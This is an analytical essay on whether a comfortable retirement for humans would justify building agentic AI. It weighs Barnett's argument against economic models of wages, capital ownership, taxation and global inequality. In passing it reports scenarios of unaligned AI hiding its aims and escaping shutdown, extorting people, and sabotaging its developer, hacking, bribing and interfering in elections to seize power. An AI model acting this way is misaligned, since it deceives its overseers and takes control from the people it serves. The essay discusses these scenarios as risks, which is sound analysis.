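# Would a comfortable retirement for humans justify building agentic AI?

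## What is claimed, and by whom?

Agentic AI is AI that plans over long periods and acts on its own in the world to pursue goals. An agentic system could, for example, set up a translation business, find its own customers and reinvest the profits for years, rather than just translate a letter on request. If such systems came to do most work better and more cheaply than people, most people could no longer earn a living, and they might no longer direct the economy either. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has claimed that building agentic AI could still be worthwhile because humans could have a comfortable retirement, meaning a secure, materially good life in which they no longer earn by working or direct the economy. They would be roughly like a former shop owner who lives well on a pension while someone else runs the shop.

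### The exchange of December 2024

Barnett made the claim almost in passing. On 6 December 2024 he published *Consider granting AIs freedom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He expected agentic AI to appear on a large scale within about a decade, and some of it to be unaligned. An unaligned AI has some goals that humans do not share, but it need not be hostile. Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. It has good reason to hide its aim and try to escape while its owners can switch it off at will and the law forbids it to own anything. It would have less reason to do either if it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. So Barnett proposed giving such systems certain legal freedoms, such as owning property and making contracts. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had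 already explored this idea. Barnett's main argument was that these freedoms would make humans safer, whatever the AIs themselves might deserve.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that AIs with no concern for people could extort them, on terms that would get worse as humans had less to offer. Barnett replied on 10 December that extortion might happen, but that he did not think it would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would probably create more value overall and both sides would gain. He added that even in less-than-ideal scenarios, people could end up with something like a comfortable retirement, which "for me personally would make the creation of agentic AIs worthwhile". He admitted that he had not fully defended or explained this, and offered to do so another time.

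Barnett's remark of December 2024 is cautious, since "could" gives no odds and "for me personally" limits the claim to what he would accept for himself. Whether a comfortable retirement would justify agentic AI for everyone is a much larger question, though he has since moved towards it. When the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom* resumed in June 2025, he wrote that he preferred to judge developments on this scale by a utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits. He thought that, for people now alive, the benefits of faster technological and economic progress significantly outweigh the risk that AIs will take power by violence. This claim concerns other people's interests as well as his own, so it needs much more support than the earlier remark.

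### How far below the ideal?

Barnett did not say how bad a "less-than-ideal" scenario could get before his claim stopped applying. The worst scenario is extinction. The next worst is a world where people survive in poverty, with wages too low to live on and no other income. A better one is comfortable powerlessness, in which people have good houses, excellent medicine and all the leisure they want, but AI systems own most of the wealth and decide most of what happens. In the best scenario, humans are rich and direct the future, including how their wealth is used.

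The retirement claim is about a future in which humans survive and live well materially but hold a small share of wealth, power or resources. The term "less-than-ideal outcome" is best kept for that future. The claim does not cover extinction or destitution, so anyone who uses it to defend building agentic AI still has to say how likely those worse outcomes are.

People could be comfortable yet powerless, because their absolute position (how much they have) can improve while their relative position (their share of the total) declines. A family with ten loaves out of a thousand eats far better than it would with one loaf out of two, though its share of the bread is one per cent instead of half. Barnett relies heavily on this distinction. One commenter feared that a fast-growing population of AIs with rights would drain away human wealth and power. Barnett accepted that the human share of both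 would fall but denied that people would be poorer for it, arguing that more traders and inventors usually raise the living standards of those who were there already, especially if they own capital.

People can lose relative position in very different ways, and in June 2025 Barnett complained that those who talk of "human disempowerment" seldom say which they mean. He was answering Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems that might be untrustworthy without letting them do damage. Barnett called it benign when a country takes in many immigrants, because the natives lose some relative influence but may grow richer by trading with the newcomers. He called occupation by a foreign army malign, since the natives also lose their freedom. Plainer names for the two are peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose relative influence lawfully,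 and violent disempowerment, in which they lose it through force, theft or killing.

Shlegeris replied that he mostly feared the malign sort. He imagined AIs that sabotage the company running them, hack, bribe and interfere with elections until they hold hard power over humanity, possibly with many deaths along the way. Much of this is nonviolent crime rather than anything like an invasion. He also thought it plausible that living humans would end up better off on average after an AI takeover. This concession helps Barnett less than it seems to, because if people might be materially better off even after a seizure of power, we cannot judge from their comfort whether the handover was acceptable. Shlegeris objected to the handover itself.

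Humans can also lose influence without any crime. Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. A city might let an AI system keep its accounts, then decide its planning applications, and then draft its budget, until no official is left who could take the work back. This would be peaceful by Barnett's test, but that would not mean anyone had chosen it.

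### The four premises

Barnett left the steps of his argument unstated, so any explicit version is a reconstruction. The following one stays close to his comment:

1. AI-driven growth is very large.
2. Humans keep a secure income from it.
3. This leaves them better off than they would be without agentic AI.
4. Being better off is enough to make the creation of agentic AI worthwhile.

Growth has to be very large because the human share of output is going to shrink. Suppose output grows by a factor *G* while the human share falls from nearly everything to a fraction *s*. If the human population stays the same, average human income is multiplied by *G* × *s*. If humans keep 5 per cent, the average person has five times today's income when output grows a hundredfold, but only half of today's income when it grows tenfold. Average income stays the same if the human share is 1/*G*. Barnett, Besiroglu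 and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. With exactly that rise, humans would need to keep a tenth of output to maintain today's average income. If growth is lower than expected after people have lost their wages, they will have little to retire on.

The second premise concerns income that does not come from work. Part of it would be capital income, which people get from owning assets, such as rent on a flat or dividends on a share. Part might be government payments. The most important condition is that this income be "secure". A worker who loses their savings can look for a job, but people whose labour sells for less than the cost of food could not support themselves by working. They would depend on others honouring their claims for the rest of their lives. Those claims might fail because AIs stole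 the assets, because a government stopped paying, or because a particular person never owned anything. In any of these cases, the people affected would get nothing from growth, however large it was. The formula above gives only an average, which can be high even if many people have nothing.

Whether a future leaves people "better off" depends on what we compare it with. In his comment, Barnett compared the future with a world in which AIs had never existed. The third premise compares it with a world without *agentic* AI, which is a harder test because that world could still contain very capable AI tools that design drugs and raise output at the request of people who remain in charge. If such tools could deliver most of the benefits, people might be far richer with agentic AI than they are today and still worse off than they could have been. The premise would then be false, even if their retirement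 were comfortable.

A reader could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because the fourth premise is a judgement about value, which growth figures cannot settle. The commenter who worried about human wealth and power also feared that people would end up in a "golden cage", rich and unable to leave. Some political philosophers define freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. On this view, the slave of a gentle master is unfree, and humans who live well only as long as AI systems allow it might be unfree too.

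The answer also depends on whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, here usually those now alive. On an impersonal view, the value of a future counts regardless of who lives in it. A medicine that cures every living patient but makes the Earth barren in three hundred years may be welcome to someone who considers only people now alive, but it will appall someone who takes the impersonal view. A comfortable retirement for the present generation could divide them in the same way.

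Another difficulty is that Barnett says creating agentic AI will have been worth it if we get the retirement, but the people who build the systems must decide before they know whether we will. The argument supports building them only if the fourth premise covers the whole gamble, including the possible bad results.

Readers who share Barnett's other views have reasons to build agentic AI that do not depend on a comfortable retirement for humans. A month after the exchange, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questioned the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be our primary goal. Barnett has also predicted that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, and has written that it would be a terrible tragedy if the AIs turned violent, but that the final outcome matters for the AIs too. The four premises cover only the part of his case that appeals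 to human interests alone, which might also persuade people who care little about the interests of machines.

### An older image

Others had pictured humanity in retirement long before 2024. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children and people as their ageing parents. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined people living on pensions paid for by automated industry.

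The idea came up at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. The roboticist James Albus and the economist Robin Hanson took part in a workshop session on economics, which the workshop's chair summarized in Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009). In the chair's example, a human-level AI costs a million dollars in 2020, and as computing gets cheaper, the price falls to a thousand dollars by 2030 and one dollar by 2040, give or take a decade. Nobody could then make a living by working, so everybody would need some capital. Albus had worked out a detailed scheme for providing it, though the chair did not insist that the scheme was feasible. The chair also wanted a better term than "singularity", which implies a point beyond which we can see nothing, and adopted Chris Peterson's suggestion of "early retirement". People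 can plan for a retirement, and the chair thought they should start planning.

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, used the image differently. After a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, he thought they had missed the larger point. Someone forced to emigrate would hardly choose a country by its answers to a survey of values. She would look for people she liked, cheap goods, and protection against theft and violence. Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be able, law-abiding trading partners. Once they far surpass us, we are more like a retiree choosing a country, who has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect her property. If the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable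 if not central place" in their world. The chair of the AGI-09 workshop quoted the passage with approval on the Foresight Institute site and pointed readers back to "early retirement".

Barnett's 2024 proposal, like Hanson's, relies on a law that both sides accept rather than on shared values. I think the comparison with emigration would favor both proposals, except that emigrants can inspect a country's record before choosing it and can often move again if they choose badly. Humanity would be retiring into a society that does not exist yet, with nowhere else to go.

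*Life after work*, by Barnett and colleagues, describes human retirees as a tiny elite with trillions of digital workers beneath them, rather than as guests in someone else's country. It predicts that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but that even small holdings of capital will be enough for a comfortable retirement. It compares humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 per cent of the workforce and receive most of the state's welfare benefits while migrants do the rest of the work. This fits badly with the 2024 proposal, because AIs that own property and keep their earnings would resemble immigrants with full rights far more than Qatar's migrant workers, and a smaller part of what they produced would reach humans. Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial stake. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, and it closes with the goal of realising this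 future as soon as possible and an invitation to software engineers to apply.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the retirement image to its widest audience in May 2026, when WIRED ran Steven Levy's interview with him, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*. According to Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, Bostrom regards the present economy as a kind of "partial slavery" because people spend so much of their waking lives on work they dislike in order to survive. Retirement would free them for creative, aesthetic or spiritual pursuits, if they could find meaning without economic pressure. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes him telling Levy that developing AI would probably raise the life expectancy of people now alive, even if it is quite risky. But Bostrom is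 describing retirement in a world where AI succeeds and people govern it well, which is near the top of the range of outcomes. Barnett offered retirement as what people could still get when things go less well, so Bostrom's hopes for the good case don't support Barnett's claim.

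## Could people live comfortably once their work earns nothing?

Barnett's claim requires people to live well without wages. Six weeks after the exchange with Byrnes, Barnett (2025) estimated in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He was still broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government welfare and charity. He thought welfare and charity especially promising if AI alignment ensures continuing support for people. But the retirement claim is supposed to hold even if much AI is unaligned, and in that case people would have to rely more on what they own.

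Barnett and colleagues compare the loss of human earnings to the end of child labour. On a poor farm, a five-year-old had to help. As machines raised the output of each hour's work, families stopped needing their children's earnings, and children's lives improved while their pay fell to nothing. So living standards can rise while earnings fall. But those children had parents who wanted to feed them and whose own wages were rising. If nobody can earn a living, something else has to provide for people as those parents did.

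### Why wages could fall while output rises

Barnett starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how workers and equipment combine to make output:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is total output, *L* is the amount of labour, *K* is the amount of capital (machines, buildings, roads) and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is the derivative of *Y* with respect to *L*:

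wage = *a* · *A* · *L*ᵃ⁻¹ · *K*ᵇ

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so extra workers lower the wage unless capital or technology grows too. Barnett treats an AI that can do any human job as extra labour. He says capital might lag behind because the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting.

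Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, so that workers receive 60 per cent of output and owners of capital receive 40 per cent. AI workers then raise the amount of labour a hundredfold, capital grows tenfold and technology stays the same. Labour multiplies output by 100 to the power 0.6, about 15.8, and capital multiplies it by 10 to the power 0.4, about 2.5. Output therefore rises about fortyfold. But a hundred times as many workers now divide labour's part of it, so the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its old level. If output was 100 to begin with, the income goes as follows:

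| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human wages | 60 | 24 |
| AI workers' earnings | 0 | 2,365 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 1,592 |
| Total output | 100 | 3,981 |

The fall in wages depends on capital growing more slowly than labour. If capital had also grown a hundredfold, or technology had improved two and a half times, the wage would have stayed the same. Barnett concedes that the simple version of his argument could mislead because AIs would also build factories and do research.

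His long-run pessimism therefore rests on land, which investment cannot increase. He adds it to the formula with its own exponent, *c*, so that *a*, *b* and *c* sum to 1. Doubling labour and capital no longer doubles output, and wages decline even when capital grows as fast as labour. Technology has more than made up for this since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett doubts that it can do so for ever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

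Once innovation slows, wages fall towards the cost of sustaining a worker. In a human economy, that cost is mainly food, and if wages drop below it, workers die until the shortage of labour pushes wages up again. An AI needs only hardware and energy. If it can do the same work for less than a person's food costs, wages can fall below what people need to survive and stay there.

Some economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. I think Barnett is right that this principle shows people would still have something to sell, but not that they would earn enough from it to buy the food they need. His probabilities are guesses rather than results of the model, and they already allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and trust in AI managers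 growing slowly.

### Who owns the AI workers?

How rich humans become in the example depends mostly on who receives the 2,365 that AI workers earn. If humans own the AI workers, they receive nearly all of an output forty times the old one, less the cost of running and replacing the AIs. If the AI workers keep their earnings, as Barnett's 2024 proposal would allow, humans who own all the capital receive 1,592 from it and 24 in wages, about 16 times their old total. (Whether AI workers deserve to keep their earnings is a separate, moral question.)

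Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat AI workers as a third kind of input, which they call artificial labour. It does a worker's job, but investors can own it and build more of it. In their model, adding artificial labour always enlarges the pool of savings that comes from owning machines and AIs. It lowers human pay if AIs can easily replace people and raises human pay if they cannot.

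Humans are much better off in both cases of the example, even though their wages fall by 60 per cent. If output grew fortyfold, they could match their old total income with 2.5 per cent of output, a fortieth of their old share. Even if AI workers kept all their earnings, humans would need to own only about 5 per cent of the capital to reach that income.

If AI raises output by less, the labour share, meaning the part of all income that goes to workers, can fall much less before workers lose income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, traces three paths for the US economy to 2030, without estimating how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output ends up 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls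 from 60 to 45 per cent. By the break-even rule, the share could fall to 60/1.32, or about 45.5 per cent, so workers as a group earn roughly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Many workers still face hardship, because nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Even a large human share of wealth may not last. People spend much of their income on living expenses, while an AI with few needs could reinvest almost all of its income. Suppose human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 5 per cent. The ratio of human to AI wealth then halves in about 35 years, and once humans hold only a small part of the total, their share halves at nearly the same pace. After a century, the ratio is about a seventh of what it was, but human wealth has grown nineteenfold. This is what Barnett means when he says people can lose relative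 position and still be better off.

### Could a government pay every adult $150,000?

People who own little would need the government to give them some of this wealth. Barnett and colleagues claim that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenues rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age for Social Security, the public pension scheme, to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

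If US output grew tenfold, the federal government could pay every American aged 16 and over $150,000 a year while collecting the same share of output as it does now. One percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so there are about 276 million Americans in that age group. Paying them all would cost about $41 trillion a year. That is more than current US output of about $32 trillion, but only 13 per cent of an output ten times as large. Federal revenue is roughly 17 per cent of output, which would be about $54 trillion in the larger economy. The payments would take three quarters of that revenue, and the remaining $13 trillion would exceed everything the federal government spends today.

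The difficulty is raising the revenue. Social Security depends mainly on a payroll tax that raises a little over 4 per cent of output. Ten times that revenue would pay each adult only about $50,000, and revenue would not grow tenfold because the tax falls on wages. In the worked example, the economy would be forty times as large, but a tax on human wages would raise less than half as much as before. Income tax has a similar weakness, since most taxed income is pay.

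Congress would therefore have to raise the $41 trillion from profits, dividends, rents, land or the earnings of AI workers. If humans owned the AIs and everything else, a 13 per cent tax on all income would be enough. If AI workers kept their earnings and paid no tax, the same payments would take about a third of all capital income, assuming the example's 60:40 split. Neither rate is extreme by today's standards. But Congress would have to rebuild the tax system while wages were disappearing, which Barnett and colleagues don't address when they write "proportionally".

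The tenfold rise must also be a rise in real output, because only real growth can pay for a retirement. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that US output grew at an annual rate of 8 per cent in current dollars in the second quarter of 2026, but only 1.5 per cent after inflation. Output growing at 8 per cent a year would increase tenfold in 30 years, but at 1.5 per cent it would take about 155 years.

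### How likely is tenfold growth?

If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, growth no longer has to wait for more people. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reduces the idea to a short formula:

growth = *s* · *q* − *δ*

Here *q* is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, *s* is the fraction of output that people invest, and *δ* is the fraction of machinery that wears out each year. If a dollar of machinery yields 50 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output and 5 per cent of machinery wears out, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. Output then takes 47 years to rise tenfold. If better machines yield a dollar a year, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year and output rises tenfold in under 17 years.

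Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth accelerates radically once machines can replace people well enough in production. Economists disagree much more about whether automation will get that far.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect "weak links" to hold back growth for a long time. In their model every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for the scarcity of others. Given their estimate of how poorly tasks substitute for one another, output would rise by only 18 per cent if machines did half of all the work people are now paid for, which is about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity.

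Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches just 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless people must still do some essential tasks. The figures are preliminary, and they depend on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

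Others think this is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows for. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* uses a model that assumes there are no such bottlenecks. It still considers bottlenecks important, but shows that automating new tasks fast enough can offset their drag on growth. Even then, explosive growth may take many decades to build up.

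Economists as a group are closer to Jones and Tonetti. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, and the median AI expert 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Output takes 67 years to rise tenfold at a steady 3.5 per cent and about 45 at 5.3 per cent, which is too long for someone who loses a job in 2035 to wait for a pension.

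But I think slow growth threatens the retirement claim less than it first appears to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links slow the economy because they are tasks people still have to do, and employers pay well for scarce work. If a few essential tasks always need people, workers' share of income eventually rises to 100%. Automation can raise pay well before that point. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, even as it lowers workers' share of income.

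So the future with disappointing growth is mostly one in which people still have paid work. This fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that machines cannot take most people's jobs without enormous gains in output. They overstate this by saying there is "no scenario" in which mass job loss comes without such gains. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can keep financing itself even when its latest step lowers total output, because it moves income to owners who reinvest it. But that result concerns single steps, and would not by itself lead to an economy that has replaced its workers without raising output.

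### What would a human hour still be worth?

Even full automation might leave people with some pay. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that full automation would break the link between wages and growth without making human work worthless. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which computers can do any job, given enough compute. Compute here means computing capacity, together with the energy and machinery for physical work. In this economy, compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

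He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. Computers must eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of human hours would otherwise hold everything back. People can still do this work alongside them, but each person then simply adds to the stock of compute. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

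*Y* = *A* · (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is all human work measured by the compute needed to replicate it, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. An hour of someone's work is worth the compute it saves. If replacing an accountant for a day takes compute that could otherwise produce $200 worth of goods, she can earn $200 a day, and her pay will stay there even if the economy grows a thousandfold. Supplementary work pays less than the compute it would take to automate, since otherwise firms would automate it.

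Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, so all human brains together would be a negligible part of the total.

He nevertheless concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If their wages in the AI economy were worth less than that output, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already use everyone efficiently.

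In the worked example, by contrast, wages fell by 60 per cent because workers needed machines and buildings, and capital had become scarce relative to a labour force that had grown a hundredfold. A group leaving for the AI-free zone would have to take its old machines along, and those machines now earn four times as much elsewhere. Restrepo's result holds when compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

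Investors might also stop funding the tools that people need for work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital can go into either robots or tools for human workers. As robots improve, investors move capital out of the tools, and wages rise only if the productivity of people with tools grows fast enough to compensate. If a third of the income in the human sector goes to the tools' owners, that productivity has to grow more than half as fast as the robots' productivity for wages to rise.

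Restrepo's guarantee also applies only to workers' total pay. If new algorithms arrive while compute is plentiful, a whole trade's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people in that trade could do. Some people would need another income even if the average wage rose.

### Land and energy

The AI-free zone has a more serious problem with things that people need but nobody can make more of. The zone's inhabitants would have to bid against AI firms for land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in that case. People need land to live on and to grow food, while AI firms may want the same land for data centres and solar panels.

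Barnett's formula with land included shows how badly people who live on wages could fare. Workers receive a fraction *a* of output and landowners a fraction *c*, so the amount of land an hour's pay can rent is proportional to *a*/*c* times the amount of land divided by the amount of labour. Technology cancels out, so if AI workers raise the labour force a hundredfold, an hour's work rents a hundredth of the land it did before. Better technology helps only by letting people house and feed themselves on less land.

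People with capital are safer, but the human share matters again for them. If landowners always receive the same fraction of output, rents rise as fast as output does. Suppose output has risen fortyfold and human income sixteenfold, as in the example where AI workers keep their earnings. A plot that used to cost 5 per cent of someone's income would then cost 12.5 per cent, which is bearable. But if the human share had fallen to break-even, incomes would be the same as before and rents forty times higher, so the plot would cost twice the person's entire income. The break-even rule protects people's ability to buy goods that factories can make more of, but not their ability to rent land, so a shrinking human share can eventually make people poorer in absolute terms too.

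Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources now account for less than 5 per cent of income, and that share is not rising appreciably. If it stayed at 5 per cent, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital would lower wages by only about a fifth, and moderate technological progress would offset the fall. Sunlight also brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses.

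That margin is enormous, but if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, then in about 61 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. The economy might need less energy per unit of output, or get it from space. If it could do neither, and nothing could replace energy or land, growth would stop and the owners of those resources would receive a rising share of income, eventually nearly all of it. People could then lose their wages without getting the growth that was supposed to make up for them.

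Restrepo replies that even if AI did not expand the supply of land and energy, the total income from wages and such resources would still rise, and humans own the resources as well as their labour. This would help people who own land, or whose government taxes land on their behalf, but not a tenant with no savings.

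## Which people would receive the income?

Barnett and colleagues concede that a country's average income could rise tenfold while some of its people were left destitute. People who own almost nothing before full automation would have only their wages, and might live "dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". But Barnett and colleagues think the risk is quite small, at least for citizens of high-income democracies. As countries have grown richer, the share of output they spend on social programmes has risen from single-digit percentages in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. The rich have not managed to stop this despite having every incentive to, which suggests that they have less political power than many people suppose.

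Even if governments keep paying people when they no longer need workers, the reply applies only to citizens of high-income democracies, and most people live elsewhere.

### Three people and one tenfold rise

Anna, Ben and Chanda are hypothetical people with made-up but plausible incomes. Anna and Ben are Americans who each earn $60,000 a year. Anna also has $200,000 in a fund that owns shares in every large company, which brings her another $10,000 a year. Ben owns nothing. Chanda earns $2,000 a year and owns nothing, and she lives in a poor country that produces $4,000 a year per adult. In this example, world output then rises tenfold and wages fall to zero. The human owners of capital, who used to receive 40 per cent of output, now receive all of it.

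Total capital income is now 25 times as large, because output is ten times as large and the owners' share is two and a half times as large. Anna's $10,000 becomes $250,000 if she still owns the same fraction of all capital. But an economy that grows tenfold will probably build a lot of new capital, which will belong to whoever pays for it. If the amount of capital also grew tenfold while Anna spent her returns instead of reinvesting them, she would own a tenth of her old fraction and receive $25,000, little more than a third of the $70,000 she used to live on. Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement, but this works best for people who can afford to keep reinvesting their returns while the economy grows. It would also work if growth came mainly from better technology, which could make existing capital earn more.

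Suppose each government takes 13 per cent of all income and divides it equally among its adults. At that rate, every American adult would receive about $150,000.

| | Today | Afterwards, without payments | Afterwards, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $70,000 | $25,000 to $250,000 | $172,000 to $368,000 |
| Ben | $60,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Chanda, if her country also grows tenfold | $2,000 | $0 | $5,200 |
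| Chanda, if her country does not grow | $2,000 | $0 | $520 |

Ben needs Congress to pass a law. Chanda needs a similar law, but her country's output would also have to rise nearly fourfold before the payment replaced her wage. Her government may have little influence over where the growth happens.

Richer countries could easily afford to help Chanda. Paying $2,000 a year to four billion people, roughly the poorer half of the world, would cost $8 trillion, or 2.5 per cent of US output if that output grew to ten times today's level. But Chanda cannot vote in American elections, and most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

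### Who owns the capital now?

Many Americans are closer to Ben than to Anna. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of the public shares that American households held, while the poorer half owned 1 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* puts that group's holdings at $13.3 trillion in early 2026, about two fifths of a year's US output.

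Property, usually a home or part of one, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is among the worst kinds of capital to own when machines take over, since it doesn't help make computers, robots or energy. Little of its price is for the land itself. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the rest of the price is for an ageing building or for being near other people, and both may lose value. Still, the owner has somewhere to live, which may matter more in retirement than the home's sale price.

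The gaps are wider worldwide. The richest tenth own 75 per cent of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*, an account of the World Inequality Report 2026. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average holding in that poorer half at about $7,550. In a fund like Anna's, that sum would bring in roughly $380 a year today. After the tenfold rise, it would bring in about $950 a year if people had spent the returns and $9,400 if they had reinvested them. The larger figure would make Chanda rich by her present standards. But people this poor can seldom leave their savings untouched for years, and many have put them into a house, a field or some animals rather than shares.

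For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their many workers far more productive. The poorest half of the world raised its share of global consumption from 7 per cent in 2000 to 12 per cent in 2025, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop, since low wages are no advantage to a factory that needs no workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

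A state with no AI industry to tax could buy shares in other countries' AI industries. When Patel later interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Trammell urged such states to start soon, either through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' share purchases. Imas thought this would be easy if AI turned out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the firms and households that used it, because an ordinary index fund would capture those benefits. He thought it would be much harder if a few private companies kept the profits. Trammell was less worried, since private firms make up well under a fifth of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

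The larger problem is finding the money. To earn $2,000 a year for each adult at a return of 5 per cent, Chanda's country would need $40,000 per adult, which is ten years of its output. If returns rose to two and a half times their original level, as Anna's did when she spent hers, the country would still need four years of output.

### Could people without capital catch up?

Ben might hope to earn enough to buy shares before his job disappears, or to start a company afterwards. The writer Rudolf Laine, quoted in Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), thinks that AI able to replace human labour would close off most such routes. Today, a rich investor who wants to build something new has to find talented people, who are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise. Many of them also care more about their own projects than about the investor's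 money. A gifted founder with little capital can therefore beat a rich competitor and become rich too. But once an AI can do the founder's work, anyone with enough money can run more copies of it. Investors would no longer need to share their profits with talented people, who would lose their best way to rise.

In Laine's view, social mobility would largely end, and people's positions would depend on what their families owned when labour lost its value. He doubts politics would undo this, because large falls in inequality have usually followed wars, revolutions, plagues or the collapse of states. One reply is that something new will become scarce, and whoever controls it will displace the old rich. This could change who is richest, but would do little for someone who owns nothing.

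In Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway, with AI as the source of wealth instead of oil, and everyone lives well. This is compatible with Barnett's claim about a comfortable retirement. Laine worries less that people without capital would go hungry than that they would lose the chance to change their own position or anyone else's.

### Would the rich keep pulling ahead?

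Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from the work of Thomas Piketty, a French economist who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When rich people bought more hammers, there were soon too few workers to use them, so each extra hammer earned less and each worker earned more. But robots can use hammers too, so with enough robots, returns need not fall as the rich accumulate capital. The people who save most and invest best would then keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

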